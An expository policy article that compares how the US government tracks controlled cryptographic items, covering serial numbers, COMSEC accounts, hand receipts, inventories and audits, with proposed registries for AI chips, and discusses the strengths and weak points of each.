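# Accounting for Controlled Cryptographic Items as a Precedent for AI Chip Registries

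## Controlled cryptographic items and AI chip registries in outline

A controlled cryptographic item (CCI) is a piece of secure communications equipment, or a component of one. It is unclassified when it holds no secret key, but its holder must still mark, track and protect it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which approves the United States government's encryption equipment, decides which items are CCIs. Every item has a serial number and a named custodian, who takes inventory at fixed intervals and must report any loss.

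An AI chip registry would keep a comparable record of the processors that train and run large AI models. It would list each chip, its holder and its location, with a new entry whenever a chip changes hands. Such registries are still largely proposals. The NSA's system was already in force in the 1980s and covers equipment held by private companies as well as government agencies, so it offers decades of experience in accounting for sensitive hardware item by item.

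### Encryption devices and their keys

Communications security (COMSEC) is the protection of government communications by encryption, along with the equipment, keys and rules this requires. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), an interagency body, sets the vocabulary for federal agencies and their contractors in a glossary known as CNSSI 4009. The committee defines the aims of COMSEC as preventing unauthorized people from learning anything from the government's telecommunications and ensuring that senders and recipients can trust that a message is authentic.

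An encryption device converts speech or data into a form that an eavesdropper cannot read, and converts it back at the other end. It follows a fixed procedure, the cryptographic logic, which the manufacturer builds into every unit of a given model. The key differs from one user to the next. It is a number, usually a string of random or pseudorandom bits, that sets up the device's operations and changes them from time to time. Someone who has the device without the key knows the procedure but lacks the number needed to reverse it.

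The device and its key are kept apart because hardware takes years to design and replace, and many people handle it in that time. A key is only data, so its owner can change it often, send it by a different route from the device, and erase it in an emergency. If the device goes missing without its key, the messages stay secret.

The STU-III, a secure telephone that came within reach of nearly every American defense contractor after 1987, is a good example. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute's *STU-III Handbook for Industry* (1997), NSA began the program behind it in 1984, aiming for a telephone about the size of an ordinary desk set that would cost $2,000. AT&T, GE and Motorola sold it. As delivered, it worked only as an ordinary telephone. To make secure calls, the contractor had to order a key from an NSA facility, which generated the key, gave it an identification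 number and loaded it into a small plastic memory device. The device went to the contractor separately from the telephone. Someone with the right clearance then plugged it in, which moved the key into the telephone's memory and left the device blank.

Usually this was only a "seed" key, good for a single call to the NSA facility, which electronically replaced it during the call with the operational key needed for secure calls to other STU-IIIs. NSA preferred to ship seed keys because one intercepted in the mail was less useful to a thief than an operational key. The contractor could then turn the blank memory device into a crypto ignition key, which stored an electronic password for that one telephone. The telephone could secure a call only while the ignition key was inserted and turned. Removing it left the operational key in the telephone's memory but made it unusable.

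Practitioners call these two conditions keyed and unkeyed. The online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines equipment as unkeyed if it contains no key, or if the user has locked the key it contains by removing the ignition key or deactivating a PIN. A STU-III could change condition several times a day, and the rules for guarding it changed each time. When keyed, it needed protection at the highest level of the information its key could protect, so a telephone with a Secret key had to be guarded much like a Secret document. When unkeyed, it needed only the care due to a high-value item, "as though it were a computer" in the words of the Department of Defense Security Institute, and the user could take the ignition key home.

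NSA could also shut a telephone out of the secure network. When it suspected that an adversary might have a key, it put that key's number on a list. At the start of a secure call, the two STU-IIIs compared lists, and the one with the older list received the newer. Neither would then make a secure call to a telephone whose key was listed. A prompt loss report therefore let NSA limit a missing keyed telephone to ordinary, unsecured calls with other users.

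### What the category covers and what it protects

The formal definition of a CCI is an administrative one. In NIST's *controlled cryptographic item (CCI)* entry, which reprints the 2015 wording of CNSSI 4009, a CCI is a secure telecommunications or information system, or a cryptographic component of one, that is unclassified and that passes through the COMSEC material control system or an equivalent. That control system is the network of accounts, depots and record offices through which the government distributes and tracks COMSEC material, and its job in this case is to provide "accountability and visibility". The item bears the words "Controlled Cryptographic Item", or just "CCI" where space is short. In other words, an item is a CCI because the authorities handle it as one, and the definition leaves open why they should. (A newer edition of the glossary dates from 2022, but NIST still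 gives the 2015 text for this term.)

The Committee on National Security Systems distinguishes CCI equipment, such as a complete telephone, from a CCI assembly, which performs the whole cryptographic function but needs a host machine to run, and from a CCI component, which performs only part of that function and may be as small as a microcircuit. Besides the STU-III, well-known examples include the KG-84, which encrypts data links, and the KYK-13, a hand-held device for carrying cryptographic keys between machines. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments, classes COMSEC devices in general as CCI, so the category also matters for allies.

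The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) says that COMSEC material in general has its own rules because hostile intelligence services continually seek it and its loss can seriously damage the national interest. A device without its key cannot decrypt anything, but tracking it still helps keep its design secret and guard against tampering.

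The design is at risk because the hardware embodies it. An adversary with a single unit can try to work out the procedure and then look for weaknesses that would affect every unit of the same model. The rules for a neighboring category support this reading, since the government seems to loosen its controls when the design holds no secret. A cryptographic high value product (CHVP) is an NSA-approved product with only unclassified components and unclassified algorithms, and without a key it is not a CCI. CHVPs carry less administrative burden and control than CCIs under the Committee on National Security Systems' *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012), the instruction that established the category.

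An adversary who obtains a telephone for a week, alters it to leak conversations and returns it to the supply chain may gain more than one who steals it. The STU-III rules therefore required telephones to travel by registered mail, by courier or with a carrier that kept them under constant surveillance. The recipient inspected the box and telephone for signs of tampering and checked the serial number against the papers. Counting alone would not detect tampering, because an altered telephone would still be present at inventory.

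The reporting rules fit this account. NSA required a report when a STU-III telephone was lost. If a user lost an ignition key, the custodian deleted it from the telephone's memory, and NSA did not want a report unless there was some sign of espionage or sabotage. The contractor could make another ignition key for about $25, but a design cannot be made secret again once an adversary has it.

### AI chips and the idea of a registry

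An AI chip is a high-end data-center processor for training or running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term in roughly this sense, which excludes the chips in laptops and game consoles. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to render images and AI researchers adopted for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips, linked into one cluster in a data center that draws a great deal of power.

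Governments care who holds these chips largely because the other inputs to AI are hard to control. Anyone with access can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that large installations are detectable, suppliers can exclude a buyer, computing power is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate several key steps of production. This concentration of production is probably the most useful of these properties for a registry, because a few companies could register every chip as it leaves the factory.

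A government might want such a record for two different purposes. The first is to detect diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a person, place or use that nobody authorized. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to competing countries, but approving a sale does not guarantee where a chip will be a year later. The second is to know who could train a very capable model, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility, and they list an international AI chip registry among the ways to improve it, along with mandatory reports of training compute from developers and cloud providers. They do not go as far as recommending a registry. The co-authors disagree about which measures would be desirable, and they warn that governing compute could expose sensitive commercial and strategic information and give holders a motive for evasion.

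At a minimum, a registry would record each chip's identity, holder and location, and log transfers. It would not record what the chip computes; workload monitoring is a separate and more intrusive proposal. Members of Congress have since introduced bills containing parts of the registry idea. A registry's designers must also choose a unit of account, the item that counts as one entry. Manufacturers mount chips on boards, boards in servers and servers in racks, and a registry could count at any of these levels, much as the CCI marking can go on a component, an assembly or a complete machine.

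### The comparison

CCIs and AI chips are both valuable, unclassified, serial-numbered hardware, and the government worries mainly about a rival obtaining them, not about the financial loss. Private companies hold both, and a contractor could even own a STU-III outright if NSA found the contractor eligible and the contractor signed a control agreement. A strict chip registry would require of data-center operators much what NSA requires of custodians: to state what they hold, show periodically that it is still there, and promptly report anything missing. Nobody seems to have published a detailed version of this comparison. Sastry and colleagues include an extended analogy in an appendix, but it is to uranium.

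The likeness has limits, some of which follow from the definitions alone. A STU-III without its key is just a telephone, and NSA could isolate a keyed one once it knew of the loss. An ordinary AI chip has no such key, and after a diversion it computes as well for the new owner as it did for the old. A loss report about a chip may help investigators, but it does not disable anything. (Remote enforcement through the hardware, another measure on the list of Sastry and colleagues, would give chips something closer to a key.)

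A chip registry could perhaps tolerate small errors that would be unacceptable in COMSEC, provided that the missing chips are not enough to build a cluster. A rival needs thousands of AI chips, so stealing one makes little difference. A single stolen encryption device can reveal the design of every unit like it, which is why the custodian has to account for each item.

Controlled cryptographic items and AI chips also differ greatly in number and in who owns them. The STU-III's predecessor had about 10,000 users, and the loan program through which many contractors obtained the STU-III itself covered about 5,700 telephones. Only companies organized under the laws of the United States or Puerto Rico could buy an STU-III outright, and they needed a government contract to do so. AI chips number in the millions, and many of their owners are foreign firms that have no US government contract or security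 clearance that could be revoked.

How much of the cryptographic system could carry over to AI chips depends first on what its accounting can detect. Inventories and loss reports may be good at finding honest mistakes but poor at finding custodians who lie, and chip smuggling mostly involves lying. It also depends on how much staff and paperwork the accounting requires and how much delay it causes, since most holders of AI chips are commercial firms that would bear these burdens. Finally, it depends on whether procedures for cleared holders under one government's authority can work for millions of chips held by companies around the world.

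## How an item is numbered, assigned to an account and transferred

In COMSEC accounting, whoever receives an item signs for it and must from then on either produce it or show who took it over. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) describes a continuous chain of receipts.

The policy behind this arrangement dates from January 1981. Reviewers decided it did not need significant changes, and the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Policy for Safeguarding and Control of COMSEC Materials* is a renumbered version of it. The Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021) still cites that version as an authority. Each armed service sets its own detailed procedures, so the Army and the Navy can handle the same radio differently.

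### Short titles, serial numbers and legend codes

Every model of COMSEC equipment has a short title made up of letters and digits, such as KG 84A. The U.S. Navy allows 24 characters for it and excludes hyphens and slashes, presumably so that one model cannot appear in the records under several spellings. Because all units of a model share its short title, most items also receive an accounting number, usually a serial number, at the point of origin. Cryptographic key also has an edition, because each edition replaces the last. In the Navy's example, "USKAT D 2333 BC 18" means number 18 of edition BC of the key called USKAT D 2333.

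The CCI marking shows that an item needs control but does not identify the item. People in the ordinary military supply system may not know short titles, so the supply catalog also uses a one-character code to show that an item needs control. The Defense Logistics Agency (2024) lists code 9 for CCIs.

Another number, the accounting legend code, determines how closely the holder must track an item. NIST's *accounting legend code* entry defines it as the minimum accounting controls for an item within the COMSEC material control system. It settles whether to track by serial number or only by quantity, and whether to report to a central office of record or keep the record locally. The central office of record holds the master record for all the accounts under it. The Navy manual and the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) both use five codes:

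| Code | Material | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical items | Account to the central office by serial number, from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical items | Account to the central office by quantity, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical items | Send the central office an initial receipt (in the Navy's version), then account locally by quantity |
| 6 | Electronically generated key | Account to the central office, from production to destruction |
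| 7 | Electronically generated key | Account locally, at the facility that generated the key |

Code 3 is no longer used. An older U.S. Army document, citing an April 1996 message, describes a gradual move of code 3 material to codes 1 and 4.

The central office still tracks some items that carry local codes. The Navy's equipment warehouse in Norfolk must account to the central office for all its code 4 stock. The central office also receives a report when code 4 material moves between a Navy account and an account outside the department. In effect, the Navy leaves the record-keeping for other code 4 items to the units that use them.

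The legend code determines how to count an item. It is independent of the item's classification, which determines who may see the item and how to store it. According to the U.S. Navy, some unclassified material and some Top Secret material have code 1.

The department or agency that produces the material assigns the code, and holders may do more than the code requires. An older U.S. Army course taught that an Army logistics agency could raise a code but only NSA could lower one.

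Tracking by quantity saves work and may be good enough for interchangeable parts. Twelve spare circuit boards need one line in the inventory instead of twelve, and a technician who swaps boards does not have to record every swap. A 1997 Army Reserve regulation had holders count complete equipment by serial number, but uninstalled components and common fill devices (hand-held key carriers such as the KYK-13) by quantity.

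A count by quantity reveals a shortage but not a substitution. If someone takes a board from the drawer and leaves a broken one of the same type, the count stays the same. And if a stolen board turns up abroad, investigators can use its serial number to find the last person who signed for it, whereas from a quantity they would learn only that somebody is one short. The Army's current rules are stricter on this point, since its property officers account for all CCIs by serial number. The same choice arises for AI chips. Inspectors who only counted accelerators in a data center would not notice that the operator had sold the working ones and filled the empty slots with dead ones.

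### COMSEC accounts and their custodians

A serial number is useful only if the records connect it to someone who must answer for the item. The COMSEC system makes this connection through the COMSEC account, which in the Navy has a six-digit number. Each military service has its own COMSEC authority, which must approve new accounts. The Navy's is the Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS), which opens and closes accounts and maintains the central office of record for the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command.

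The commander of the unit then appoints a custodian (called an account manager in newer documents) and at least one alternate, who does the same work when the custodian is away. The U.S. Army requires both to have a security clearance and to complete two courses before appointment. The custodian must be a commissioned or warrant officer, a sergeant of grade E-6 or above, or a civilian of grade GS-7 or above. An alternate may rank somewhat lower. An account with Top Secret material needs three alternates, because two people must be present whenever anyone handles Top Secret key.

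Commanders remain responsible for the account after appointing a custodian, and Army commanders remain responsible even if they let a subordinate sign on their behalf. Under the Navy's rules, the alternate and the custodian share responsibility equally. So when an item is missing, several named people have to explain it, and at least one has authority over the others.

A company can establish and operate an Army COMSEC account only if a government contract authorizes it. The company may then appoint its own employees as custodian and alternates, but they must hold grades comparable to those of their government counterparts, as listed on the form that sets out the contract's security requirements. To receive CCIs, the company also needs a Department of Defense activity address code, which identifies it as a legitimate destination in the military supply system. CCIs meant for a contractor go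 to the supporting military account unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

Only service members and civil servants may serve as custodians of the U.S. Navy's own accounts. A contractor's employee may work there as a clerk or act as a witness, but only under the custodian's supervision. NCMS reviews requests to release Navy COMSEC material to contractors and helps NSA set up accounts for them where necessary.

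The requirements for individuals have long been similar. According to Route Fifty's *Navy changes policy on contractors, encrypted communications* (2007), contractors who wanted access to Navy COMSEC material had to be US citizens with a suitable clearance and a strict need to know. The commander of the Naval Network Warfare Command had to approve their access to cryptographic equipment in advance. The current rules are spread over several documents. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon checklist, lists among its authorities an NSA manual on the control of COMSEC material and 32 CFR 117, the federal regulation for companies that hold classified information.

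The U.S. Army does not require a clearance for access to an unkeyed CCI, but it limits access to U.S. citizens with a valid need. A foreign national can get limited access if a written request justifies it on operational grounds and the command's security authority agrees.

Everyone who signs for a CCI has therefore already gone through some kind of approval, and the authorities know about every account before it receives its first item. A chip registry would need to set up something like an account for each buyer, or rely on what sellers report about their customers.

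### Hand receipts

Custodians issue most of the equipment in their accounts to users such as radio operators and aircrews, whom the manuals call local elements. These users sign a hand receipt for what they take, usually on Standard Form 153 (SF 153), the COMSEC Material Report, which is also used for transfers between accounts.

Before issuing anything, an Army custodian checks that the recipient has the right clearance, a suitable place to store and use the material, and a documented need for it. The recipient compares the material with the receipt, corrects any mistake and initials the correction. The custodian keeps the signed original and the recipient keeps a duplicate. When the recipient brings the material back, the custodian hands over the original as proof that everything was returned. If the material stays out for a long time, the custodian must prepare new receipts for signature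 every two years.

The hand receipt makes the user responsible for safeguarding the item, but the central office of record still lists it under the same account, and the U.S. Army expects the custodian to keep accounting for it there. The central office therefore does not have to track thousands of small movements within units, and the custodian has a strong motive to do so.

Some users belong to a different organization from the account that supplies them. For example, a squadron that moves between bases may draw its material from whichever base it is visiting. In such cases, the U.S. Navy requires a written agreement that sets out each side's responsibilities. It also forbids a unit to receive material under more than one account unless the unit is away from its home account. Without this rule, a unit could cover a shortage in one account with an item from another.

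Much the same division of labor could work for AI chips. A cloud company could keep its own records of servers it moves between halls of the same data center, and the registry would need to record only which company had custody of the chips and at which site.

### Transfers and the central office of record

Army custodians must use a transfer report, not a hand receipt, to move accountable material between accounts, because the item has to leave one account's records and enter the other's. The sending custodian lists each item's short title, quantity, serial number and legend code on an SF 153 and ships the form with the items. The receiving custodian checks the items against the form and signs it.

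An older U.S. Army manual, written for an earlier generation of software, explains most plainly what happens to the paper next. The recipient filed one copy, returned the original to the sender and sent another copy to the Army's central office of record. All three then had a record of the transfer, so the sender could prove that it was no longer responsible for the items, and the central office could charge them to the new account. Custodians now create and keep many of these records on dedicated workstations, but the sequence is much the same.

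A custodian who wanted to falsify a transfer would have to alter a record that other people also hold. The central office can compare an account's reports with what others say they sent to it. This is effective against carelessness and against one person acting alone, but much less so if sender and recipient collude, because their copies will agree.

The Army, the Navy and NSA each have a central office, and NSA's takes part in the security reviews of contractors' COMSEC accounts. The Department of Defense also makes NSA responsible for a National Office of Record that oversees all the central offices. The U.S. Army's *Comsec Accountability*, an older training text, describes a plan to set up a field office of record during a conflict in case the Army's central office was too far away. Custodians in the theater would report to the field office, which would send consolidated updates home.

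Under U.S. Army rules, another service or agency that receives a CCI becomes accountable for it only when the item enters its COMSEC account. Until then, the sender has no proof that the item arrived. If no receipt comes back, the sender has good reason to call the recipient and the carrier, since a lost form is easy to replace if the recipient has the item. If nobody can find the item, the Army treats the loss of accountability as a reportable COMSEC incident. The Navy's manual has separate provisions for notifying the intended recipient of a CCI shipment and for handling shipments that do not arrive.

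Sellers in ordinary commerce have much less reason to check that goods arrived. Once a distributor has paid for a shipment of AI chips, the manufacturer may never ask whether they reached the address on the invoice. A registry could copy the COMSEC system by leaving chips registered to the seller until the buyer confirmed receipt. The confirmation would provide little assurance, though, if the buyer were a shell company willing to sign a false receipt.

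### COMSEC accounts and property books

Most organizations that hold CCIs follow the chain described so far, but the Army and the Air Force account for CCIs mainly through their ordinary property systems. An Army unit has a property book, which lists its equipment in general, and a property book officer who is responsible for it. Under Army supply rules reproduced by Barton Community College, only COMSEC custodians account for classified COMSEC equipment, which never passes through normal supply channels, while property book officers account for unclassified COMSEC equipment.

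In an Army brigade, the COMSEC custodian is responsible for the key, and the property book officer is responsible for the radio that uses it. According to the U.S. Army, every service and agency except the Army and the Air Force tracks CCIs in the COMSEC system. In a Navy unit, the same custodian may therefore be responsible for both the key and the radio.

The official definition of a CCI allows either approach because it accepts an "equivalent" control system. The Army probably chose its approach because a brigade may have a large number of encrypted radios, many installed in vehicles already on the property book, and because an unkeyed radio does not need a cleared custodian.

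An ordinary property book is a local record, but the Army wants to know where each CCI is across the whole service. Property book officers therefore record each CCI's serial number and unique item identifier and send them to a central Army database. An Army logistics office at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama manages the database contract.

The reporting is part of a wider Pentagon program for sensitive equipment. DPAS's *Unique Item Tracking (UIT) Reporting*, part of the guidance for the Pentagon's property accounting software, calls the branch for CCIs the Controlled Cryptographic Item Serialization Program. Anyone who holds a reportable item must report each transaction to a central registry. The Defense Logistics Agency lists CCIs among its tracking programs alongside small arms, certain missiles and rockets, tritium and material related to nuclear weapons, where the loss of a single item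 could also matter.

This program is probably a closer model for a chip registry than the COMSEC account is. It adds a central record of serial numbers to property records that units keep anyway, and the people who keep those records are not security specialists. Data-center operators already have inventories of their servers, so a registry could take reports from those inventories and might not require separate records.

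### One radio from factory to destruction

Suppose a company builds a hand-held radio, the KX 90, with NSA-approved encryption, and one unit has serial number 4471. This unit is a CCI with legend code 1. The custodian of the company's COMSEC account enters it in the account's records, and NSA's central office of record charges it to the company.

An Army brigade has ordered the radio. The company's custodian lists it on an SF 153 and ships it without a key. The brigade's property book officer inspects the radio for tampering, compares the number on the casing with the number on the form, signs the form and returns a copy. The company files this copy as proof of delivery, and NSA's central office takes the radio off the company's account. The property book officer enters the radio in the brigade's property book and reports serial number 4471 to the Army's central database. The radio is now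 accounted for in the ordinary property system instead of the COMSEC system.

A sergeant signs a hand receipt for a radio, and the property book officer keeps the receipt. To make secure calls she also needs a key, which she gets from the brigade's COMSEC custodian. He checks her clearance and her need for the key, has her sign an SF 153 for it, and keeps the form. She is now accountable to the property book officer for the radio and to the custodian for the key. Once she loads the key, the radio takes on the key's classification, and nobody may send it through the ordinary supply system until she erases the key.

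After three years the radio breaks down. The sergeant erases the key, and a qualified technician confirms the erasure and removes the batteries. The brigade sends the radio through supply channels to Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania and gets a receipt. An older U.S. Army course describes using an SF 153 as the hand receipt for equipment sent out for repair and later returned. Technicians repair the radio and seal it with new tamper-detection labels. They record the labels' serial numbers so that a later inspector can tell whether someone has opened the casing and replaced the labels.

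The Army then decides that the Navy has more use for the radio. Army headquarters must approve the transfer, and the manager of the Army's wholesale inventory must authorize it in writing. When the radio arrives, the Navy custodian signs an SF 153, enters serial number 4471 in the COMSEC account and returns a receipt. The Army removes the radio from its own records, and the Navy's central office of record charges it to the new account. A sailor signs a local custody document and installs the radio in a patrol boat.

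When the model becomes obsolete, the custodian follows the disposition instructions from NCMS. If they require destruction, an authorized official and a witness destroy the radio and prepare a destruction report. The central office uses this report to close the entry for serial number 4471. Signatures show who had the radio at each stage as it passed through a company, a brigade, a depot and a boat.

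### Where the chain can break

If the brigade's clerk mistypes 4471 as 4417 when the radio first arrives, the property book lists a radio the brigade does not have and omits one it does. If another unit has the real 4417, the central database then shows one radio in two places, which quickly reveals the mistake. Otherwise the mistake may last until someone reads the number off the casing during an inventory.

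Correcting a wrong serial number appears to be difficult by design. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon is retiring a small-arms transaction that allowed corrections to the central registry without a matching action in the supply system. In the active tracking programs, every change to serial-number data needs such an action. This is tedious for a clerk who has swapped two digits, but it also prevents anyone from hiding a missing item by editing only the registry.

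Shipments between the two channels are another weak point. When the radio goes from the Army to the Navy, it moves from a property book to a COMSEC account, which different offices maintain. If the Army closed its entry on the day of shipment and the Navy opened one only on arrival, neither record would show the radio in transit. The Pentagon-wide tracking program should narrow this gap because it collects reports from both sides, but it relies on the people who keep those records to file the reports.

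Custodians sometimes find items that are not on any account's books. A Navy custodian who finds one files a possession report, which returns it to the records. The U.S. Army treats an item "found on installation" as a reportable incident. This is reasonable because finding a device that nobody was looking for means an earlier inventory was wrong, and anyone may have had the device in the meantime.

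The hardest case may be an item inside a larger system. The sailor who installed the radio in the patrol boat might have mounted it behind a panel that hides the serial number. To read the number, a custodian has to reach the radio, and the Army warns that inspecting or dismounting a connected device may accidentally erase its key or set off its tamper mode. If the CCI is a component within the radio, the custodian may not be allowed to look at it, because only trained maintainers with the appropriate clearance may remove the protective covers and outer casings of Army CCIs.

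In practice, a custodian will often check that the boat is there and infer that the radio is still in it. This is reasonable as long as nobody has opened the equipment, which the numbered tamper labels are meant to reveal. The inference fails when a technician replaces a faulty component and forgets to report the new serial number, because the records still list the old component.

A chip registry would face the same difficulty in choosing its unit of account. If the registry counts racks, an inspector can check an entry by walking down the aisle, but will not notice if a few chips are missing. If it counts chips, the inspector must either have machines shut down and opened or trust a serial number that the machine reports electronically, and every repair that replaces a chip requires a new entry.

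## Inventories and audits, at home and abroad

Receipts show who should have an item, but someone has to check that it is there. At fixed intervals, custodians count what they hold and reconcile the result with the central office of record, and auditors from outside the unit periodically check the custodians' work. The United States also wants regular counts of the encryption equipment and some of the weapons it sells to other governments. These foreign counts most closely resemble checking on an exported AI chip.

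### Who counts, and how often

The U.S. Navy requires a count of all COMSEC material twice a year, including the code 4 items that the central office mostly leaves to the units. The account number determines the months. For example, inventories for account 123456 are due in January and July, and those for account 390000 in June and December. The dates are presumably staggered so that the inventories do not all reach the central office at once.

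The Army counts its CCIs more often, although it keeps most of them on ordinary property books. Under the supply rules summarized in Barton Community College's *CIIC Cheat Sheet*, units count unclassified CCIs every quarter and must research the cause of any discrepancy. They count firearms and ammunition every month, so the Army seems to consider missing weapons more urgent than missing CCIs.

In a Navy account, the custodian or an alternate counts the items with a qualified witness. They must see each item and read its short title and any serial number. If a user has an item on a hand receipt, the custodian may let the user count it with a witness and report in writing, although the Navy encourages custodians to check these items in person.

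A change of custodian requires an extra count, with the outgoing custodian counting and the incoming one witnessing. This is probably the most reliable count, because the witness is about to become responsible for any shortage and has good reason to look closely. The outgoing custodian remains responsible until the central office has reconciled the result. If a custodian is away for more than 60 days, the unit must appoint a new one and do the same count. Ballistic missile submarines change crews often, so they count at each crew change and are exempt from the normal schedule while operational.

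The custodian cannot always see an item in person. If a device has been at a repair shop for less than a year, the custodian may count it from the receipt. After a year, the shop must confirm in writing that it has the device, or the custodian must go and see it. In spaces closed to the custodian, the person in charge does the count and sends in the result. Units in combat may postpone the inventory, but must complete one within 45 days of the end of the combat situation. These exceptions are sensible, but each either relies on someone else's word instead of the custodian's own inspection or delays the count.

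Components sealed inside a larger machine are harder to inventory. The Navy forbids custodians and users to open a host device just to look for the CCI inside; only repair facilities and depots may open it. Custodians and users instead assume that the CCI is there if the device works as designed. This is a fair test of the component's presence, since a radio that still makes secure calls must contain something that encrypts them. But it does not identify the specific component, because a substitute of the same type would work equally well. An inspector could similarly test an AI server without removing any chips, by giving it a standard computation and timing it.

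### Matching the count to the central record

In January, the Navy's central office sends account 123456 an electronic request for an inventory. The custodian has 30 days to return a list of everything on the account's books, including items out on hand receipts. The central office's system compares this list with the master record and sends back the differences. Items that appear only in the master record are "short," and those only on the account's list are "excess."

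Custodians can clear most differences without help, usually by sending in a report that the central office never received. For example, if the master record still lists a radio that the unit gave to another ship, the custodian sends the transfer report and the central office removes the radio from the account. The custodian has 90 days from the original request to resolve all differences, and reminders go out after 30, 60 and 90 days. Missing the deadline counts as a "practice dangerous to security", which is less serious than a COMSEC incident, and the account is named in a general message listing delinquent accounts.

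Some mismatches come only from how people write serial numbers. Some KG-175 encryptors, for example, have a letter before or after the number, but the central office tracks only the digits. A chip registry taking reports from thousands of companies would need to settle on one format at the start, or its staff would spend much of their time on these mismatches.

This exchange only compares one set of records with another, and the Navy tells custodians to send the list without waiting for the physical count to finish. If a thief took a radio in December, both records would still list it in January, and only the physical count could detect the theft. The central office therefore withholds its clearance certificate until the account reports that it has finished counting. The office has to rely on that report, because the signed inventory sheets stay with the unit unless the office asks for a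 copy.

Navy custodians also compare records every month, without a physical count, and have five working days to resolve any differences. This takes little work and catches clerical mistakes before they accumulate. A data center operator could similarly send a registry a monthly list of its chips, but the list would not prove that the chips were still in the building.

### How long a loss can go unnoticed

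The interval between counts limits how quickly a custodian can discover a loss. Suppose a custodian makes an honest and complete count every *T* months, and an item is equally likely to disappear at any time between two counts. If it disappears *t* months after a count, nobody notices for *T* − *t* months, so the delay averages *T*/2 and can be as long as *T*. With a count every six months, a loss goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at worst.

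| Interval between counts | Where it applies | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Army firearms | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 3 months | Army CCIs on property books | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 6 months | Navy COMSEC material | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Closely monitored weapons sold abroad | 6 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | Audits of Army and Navy COMSEC accounts | 12 months | 24 months |

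The average delay is a good guide for accidental losses, which can happen at any time. A thief who knows the schedule will take the item just after a count, so for theft it is safer to plan for the longest delay. That delay can be longer than the table suggests. When a Navy inventory coincides with a change of custodian, the unit has 60 days from the request to finish it. An item that the custodian sees on the first day of one such period and the last day of the next could go unchecked for about eight months.

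The same arithmetic gives the number of undetected missing items at any moment. Suppose a company with 10,000 devices loses 1 percent of them a year, or 100 devices, at a steady rate. If it counts them every six months, each loss goes unnoticed for an average of three months, so about 25 devices are missing without its knowledge at a typical moment. That number would be alarming for encryption devices, though it might be tolerable for AI chips. Quarterly counts would halve it but double the work.

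Shipments have a separate timetable. A Navy recipient must report receipt within three business days. If no receipt arrives, the sender issues a reminder 30 days after shipment and two more at ten-day intervals. If the recipient still hasn't answered 60 days after the first reminder, the sender must file an incident report. A shipment could therefore be missing for about 90 days before the sender has to report it.

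All these figures are reliable only if the people counting are honest. If the custodian and the witness both sign for a radio they have not seen, the next inventory is no more likely to reveal the loss than the last one, so someone from outside has to check.

### Audits by outsiders

NSA or the military service that sponsors a COMSEC account must inspect it. According to STIG Viewer's copy of the Pentagon checklist, unresolved findings could lead to the loss or compromise of equipment or keys. Every Navy account must have a formal audit every 24 months. The Naval Communications Security Material System's manual for auditors, *Communications Security (COMSEC) Material System (CMS) Central Office of Record (COR) Audit* (2017), sets out the procedure.

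Auditors come from one of 11 regional teams or from the headquarters directly above the unit being audited, and may not audit accounts in their own unit. They must be U.S. citizens with a clearance at least as high as the material in the account. They must also have worked as a custodian or principal alternate for at least a year, so that they know the difficulties firsthand. Before working alone, they attend a seminar, observe an audit and conduct two under supervision. They repeat the seminar every three years.

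Units know about these visits in advance. At least 90 days before an audit is due, the regional team asks the unit's headquarters whether it wants to do the audit itself. Custodians also assess their own accounts twice a year using the auditors' checklists. A unit can ask for a training visit before the audit, and the results normally go only to the unit and NCMS, the Navy's COMSEC authority.

The auditor first reads the previous audit, the latest self-assessment and any incident reports. The audit itself covers management practices, records and the rooms where the unit stores its material. The auditor may ask staff to demonstrate an inventory or a destruction. The audit also covers the account's users. Among users in other organizations, the auditor must visit at least three but may skip those more than 50 miles away.

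A Navy account fails if the auditor finds one COMSEC incident, three practices dangerous to security, or too many major administrative errors. The error limit rises with account size, from 10 for accounts with up to 120 line items to 40 for those with more than 500. An account with 250 line items can pass with 20 such errors, so a pass does not mean the records are perfect. Problems the unit found and reported before the audit do not count against it unless they persist. This rule is wise because it gives custodians a reason to report a loss rather than hope the auditor misses it.

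If a unit fails, the auditors or the unit's headquarters must repeat the audit within 90 days. If the auditor, headquarters and NCMS agree, the unit can instead report that it has corrected everything and receive a satisfactory grade without a second visit. Storage rooms that fail need repairs or a waiver, which can last up to 12 months.

The Army also audits its COMSEC accounts every two years. Hernandez (2025), in *The Army's Communications Security audit and inspection program*, describes a team of nine civilian auditors who travel the world and count all the key and equipment in each account they visit. Counting the items checks a dishonest custodian more directly than examining records does. But most Army CCIs are on property books, not in COMSEC accounts, so the team presumably does not count them.

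An older Army course text, *COMSEC Account Audits*, explains that the Army normally scheduled its audits but could also conduct them without notice. It gave priority to accounts that were large, held sensitive material, or showed signs of trouble, such as accounting problems at the central office or the unauthorized absence of a custodian.

Advance notice of an audit matters less when items are tracked by serial number. A custodian who has lost radio 4471 cannot hide the loss by borrowing another radio for the day, because the serial number would not match. Borrowing does work for items tracked only by quantity. A chip registry that recorded only how many chips each site held would therefore need surprise or simultaneous inspections to prevent two sites from showing an inspector the same chips in different weeks.

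According to Hernandez, some of the most common findings in Army audits are:

- inaccurate records of destruction
- inadequate physical security
- failure to account for material
- inventories that the unit did not conduct or did not properly document
- failure to control access to COMSEC facilities

Hernandez's list of audit findings shows that inventories themselves are often faulty, even though custodians know that an auditor will come. Hernandez does not give the share of accounts that fail or say how often each finding occurs, so readers cannot judge from the list how well the system works.

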